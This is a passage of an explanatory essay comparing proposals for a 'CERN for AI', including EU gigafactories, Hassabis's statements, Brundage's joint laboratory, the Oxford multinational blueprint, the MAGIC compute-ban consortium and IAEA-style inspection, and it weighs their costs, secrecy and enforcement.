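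This preserves one important part of the original, since CERN also supplies equipment that Chatham House, the British policy institute, calls "prohibitively expensive". But CERN has to share its results, while a start-up that trains a model at a gigafactory will usually want to sell it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender specifications call for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model".

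The purpose is also more openly competitive than CERN's. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) describes the scheme as an attempt to close the gap with American and Chinese AI. CERN's founders also wanted to compete with American and Soviet physics, which no European country could match alone. But other countries lose nothing when CERN discovers a particle, whereas a European AI company that wins customers may take them from an American one. For now, Europe will also depend on American suppliers to compete. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

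CERN's Large Hadron Collider started in 2008 and is still the most powerful particle accelerator in the world, but AI chips fall behind within a few years. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's supercomputers, most of them from an earlier generation. Only 4,480 were Nvidia H100s, the type that the company xAI was then installing by the hundred thousand. A government can expect decades of physics from an accelerator, but if it pays for an AI cluster, it will have to decide within a few years whether to buy the next one.

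## A single international laboratory for the most advanced AI

In the joint-laboratory and monopoly senses of "CERN for AI", scientists from many countries would build the most advanced AI in one international organisation. A gigafactory's operator, by contrast, would let its customers decide what to build. Some people want an international laboratory that only studies how to make AI safe. This is the pooled-research sense, applied to a narrower subject.

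### British interest in 2023

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak wanted both a CERN for AI and a body like the IAEA, but he did not spell out what either would do. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) list him among the leaders then calling for international AI bodies. They cite a Financial Times report from June that he would lobby President Biden for a British "leadership" role in AI, so national standing was probably part of the appeal. They also list Ian Hogarth, who had written an essay for the same newspaper in April called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" and soon afterwards became chair of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, a national body that tests companies' models, while Sunak's CERN for AI seems to have gone no further.

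### What Hassabis has meant by it

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the comparison in October 2023, while Britain was preparing to host a summit on AI safety. He told the Guardian that oversight could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). According to the technology site OODA Loop, he wanted this to be followed "eventually" by an international "Cern for AI safety" to do research, and perhaps "one day" by an equivalent of the IAEA to carry out audits. The plan would not have restricted what DeepMind or its competitors could build.

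Hassabis has also spoken of a "CERN for AGI", probably first in early 2025, and again gave co-ordinated safety research as its purpose. At other times he was less specific. At the Paris summit in February 2025 he said that rules for AI had to be international, but Axios (2025) noted that he had no particular plan for achieving this. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an April interview for Time, Perrigo (2025) asked what kept him up at night, and Hassabis named co-operation between countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI".

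By January 2026 he was connecting CERN with those final steps. He said that he sometimes talked about setting up an international equivalent of CERN for AI, and that a rigorous scientific approach to the final steps would need much better international co-operation than there was. He thought a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed at least on minimum standards.

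A few months later he told the interview show Huge Conversations, with some regret, that in his ideal world the best scientists would have worked together in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and made sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. He accepted that this might have taken a decade or two longer, but people would have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. By then, however, he was running one of six or seven leading companies, and Chinese laboratories were competing too. In April he told an audience that international co-operation was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today", according to Fortune (2026).

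A laboratory that takes an extra ten or twenty years can work only if every serious developer joins or someone stops those that stay out, because they could otherwise overtake it. Hassabis has not called for a ban, but his later version of the idea seems to need either a ban or a degree of voluntary restraint that he considers unlikely.

Hassabis's detailed proposal of July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, was for a different kind of institution. He asks the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body could also co-ordinate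 a slowdown among the leading laboratories. The essay does not mention CERN. The proposed body would be closest to the auditor that Hassabis had put last in 2023, except that one country would be in charge of it.

Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An American body is much quicker to create than a treaty organisation, and he hoped it would lead to shared international standards. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that it is unclear why China would take any notice of the watchdog.

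### Brundage's joint laboratory

In late 2024, Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described a joint laboratory in far more detail. In his version, countries and companies would pool computing power, engineers and eventually trade secrets in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. He compared the current AI industry to a world where one person has to put up each building alone, even though award-winning architects believe a mistake could kill everyone.

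He argues that because AI smarter than people would expose everybody to risk, it is only fair that everybody should benefit from it and that no single company or government should make the decisions. He also argues on practical grounds that when projects compete, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one of them, which may not be the one with the most capable model. And a project with a long lead could slow down when it ran into a safety problem, which is hard for a company with several rivals close behind it.

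The order of the work matters. Members would begin with chips and data centres so secure that nobody could steal a model from them, because otherwise more reckless groups would probably get anything they built. They would then do safety research together, search one another's models for dangerous behaviour, and agree on how large a risk of catastrophe was acceptable. They would wait until then to combine their resources to develop AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would spread the benefits, for example by giving people remote access to the best models and releasing weaker ones.

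Brundage wanted the United States to lead. He thought the early members should include its closest intelligence allies, the EU, and countries essential to making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He also thought the project would have to address the question of China before long. Participants could commit resources gradually. For example, one company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Members could also sign pledges that took effect only when enough others had signed.

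Work on AI below the frontier would continue as before, outside the project. Brundage wrote that competing with the project at the frontier "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the collaboration had got. His plan could therefore start in the joint-laboratory sense of the phrase and end in the monopoly sense. He had no settled view on military uses, left the commercial terms for others to work out, and wasn't sure he wanted to keep using the name "CERN for AI".

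### The Oxford blueprint

Brundage thought the United States had to be in the project from early on. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project for countries other than the United States and China. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the memo in November 2025, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Holger Hoos, who co-founded CLAIRE. It is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have its data copied, while a country that avoids them could fall behind economically and militarily.

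Their economic argument is close to the original one for CERN. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. They project that the most expensive training run will go from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion, though they warn that the method behind these numbers is shaky. The partners would pool compute, researchers and data, and share the cost of having experts label the data.

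Some of the memo's optimism seems unjustified. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes anyone who comes from such a country, even if they built their career in California. The memo also relies on five European gigafactories being ready by 2027, and none exists yet.

The founding members would decide whether to license their models, host them centrally or release them openly. They would be guaranteed access, and the memo lists stronger armed forces among the benefits, a purpose CERN's treaty would not allow. Nobody outside the partnership would have to stop building frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues cite both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus may be the better comparison, because several European countries backed it to compete with American aircraft makers.

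### MAGIC and the ban on everyone else

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the clearest example of the monopoly sense. Hausenloy and colleagues, one of whom worked at the AI company Conjecture, published the plan in the same autumn as Hassabis's "Cern for AI safety". They thought that testing a finished model could come too late because a system might become dangerous during training, so somebody had to be able to watch the training and stop it. They believed this required one tightly controlled facility and a ban on doing the same work anywhere else.

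States would create MAGIC by treaty. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Joining would not give a country access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to take part in the ban, but only a few scientists to do the most advanced work. These scientists would be chosen based on their expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, to some extent, where they come from.

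The ban would apply to any training run above a certain amount of computation. The paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a strict limit even in 2023, since by common estimates OpenAI had used about twenty times as much to train GPT-4. Members would require cloud-computing companies, which already measure their customers' usage, to block larger runs, and would also check on one another. In the longer term, they would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

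The plan depends on computing power being a good guide to what a model can do. If developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, dangerous models will fall below the limit. The proposed answer is to keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and make the ban harder to enforce.

Inside the facility, scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could understand and prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be specialised systems for scientific problems, such as finding a cure for cancer. Because scientific knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, MAGIC could give it to all members. Members would have to agree on how to divide any later profits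 from general-purpose AI.

Narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, would remain legal everywhere. This would spare most of the AI industry as it was in 2023, though probably not the large chatbots, which are general-purpose models and take a lot of computation to train.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether any of this is politically possible, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries might first impose national bans and then turn them into a treaty. This omission matters because the countries that lead in AI would have to give up the most. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), adds that a worldwide cap on compute would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race, but that again assumes the world has already agreed to the cap.

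### What MAGIC takes from CERN

The MAGIC paper never uses the phrase "CERN for AI" and mentions CERN only in two notes. The first describes CERN as a collaboration that keeps exclusive access to its own machines, but cites a CERN news item about releasing collider data to the public. Controlling access to a machine is also very different from forbidding others to build one. The second note mentions that CERN scientists who handle classified information need a security clearance. This is unlikely to be typical of CERN, which must publish its results and is barred from military work.

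The paper's model for secrecy is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, rather than CERN. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison if they gave away secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

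Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to depart from CERN's rule on publication and vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. A discovery about AI safety can also show how to build stronger AI. Suppose MAGIC's scientists found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller and more controllable model. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. A laboratory with purely defensive aims might therefore still need to keep many of its findings secret.

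Brundage wanted less secrecy. He argued that nobody should be able to copy the models, but that the public should know what the organisation is doing, whistleblowers should have strong protection, and outside scientists should be able to study the models through special interfaces or on site. He thought too much secrecy would make other countries suspect an attempt to get ahead of them. Even so, he considered dividing the technical secrets among different teams so that no single leaker could reveal everything.

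### Is one project safer than several?

One site is easier to guard than ten, and a developer without close rivals has less reason to rush. Both advantages depend on how much of the most advanced AI development the project includes. MAGIC would get them in full if its ban worked. Brundage's collaboration would get them gradually as companies joined, and he conceded that it could slow down only as far as outside competitors allowed. The Oxford partnership would add another developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues answer that a responsible project could start a "race-to-the-top" by attracting scarce researchers, which would push companies to behave better. That might work on companies that are losing staff, but a company that is ahead and can pay more would have little reason to change.

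Critics of concentration worry most that a government or small group could take over the organisation with by far the most capable AI, and might then be very hard to remove. Brundage listed this among the worst outcomes, but replied that many people can share decisions about a technology even when it is kept in one place. Electricity companies are often monopolies, but governments oblige them to serve everyone, and CERN's member states govern its machines jointly. He suggested asking the public about the rules for the AI's behaviour, requiring wider approval for riskier decisions, and giving some decisions to people chosen at random.

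Voting rules would protect the members of an AI laboratory only as long as the people with physical control of the machines obeyed the vote, so Brundage's system of shared decisions depends heavily on the security measures in his first step. CERN's example offers limited reassurance, because nobody could use a particle accelerator to defy CERN's council.

One laboratory is also a single point of failure. If a spy got in, or its scientists settled on a mistaken theory of safety, there might be no other group to notice the problem or make up for it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. They cite Bengio for an alternative they would accept, a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, but say it would be harder to secure. Brundage agreed that the project could turn into an ineffective bureaucracy,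 and wanted its founders to plan in advance how to close it down.

An earlier plan for an international monopoly on a dangerous technology failed. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union did not accept. Brundage thought that AI might go better because it began in private companies instead of a military programme, and because making advanced chips depends on a handful of firms, such as the Dutch company ASML. The second point is stronger because dependence on a few firms makes a ban easier to enforce, but it doesn't give the United States and China a reason to agree to one.

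*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explores sharing the benefits of AGI without an international laboratory, by leaving its development to companies and encouraging people all over the world to own shares in them. This would need far less agreement between governments, but the companies could keep racing each other.

### Inspectors first?

Some AI safety campaigners consider the idea a distraction. They accept that a single project would help if the leading companies merged into it and everyone else paused, but they do not expect that to happen. They think the versions that governments might actually fund would do little for safety. A new public laboratory would start well behind the leading companies and add one more competitor, and a research centre without legal powers would not change those companies' incentives. These campaigners would begin with a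 treaty that sets "red lines", which no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check that developers comply.

The argument assumes that the problem is a lack of enforcement and political will, and that more research would not help much. It will be less convincing to someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI, because inspectors cannot check for a safe design that nobody has invented. Chatham House notes that no single global institution exists for research on safer AI, and a safety laboratory like the one Hassabis suggested in 2023 would fill that gap.

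Inspection has one clear advantage over a monopoly, which is that it does not require a joint laboratory. A monopoly would still need inspection, since its members would need proof that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model. MAGIC's enforcement plan includes mutual checks, which the proposal compares to an IAEA for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes controls without a joint laboratory. These include limits on the scale of training, a system for tracking chips and verifying their use, and legal bans on dangerous research. The paper argues that this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but says that the political will does not yet exist. An inspectorate with the power to stop the leading developers would therefore face much of the same resistance as MAGIC.

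Governments might find it easier to start with a weaker inspectorate that tests AI models, and could give it more authority later. The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors their best-known job, although campaigners who want a treaty first sometimes cite the nuclear case. Hassabis's July proposal would similarly start with voluntary tests and make them compulsory later, but it would begin in one country.
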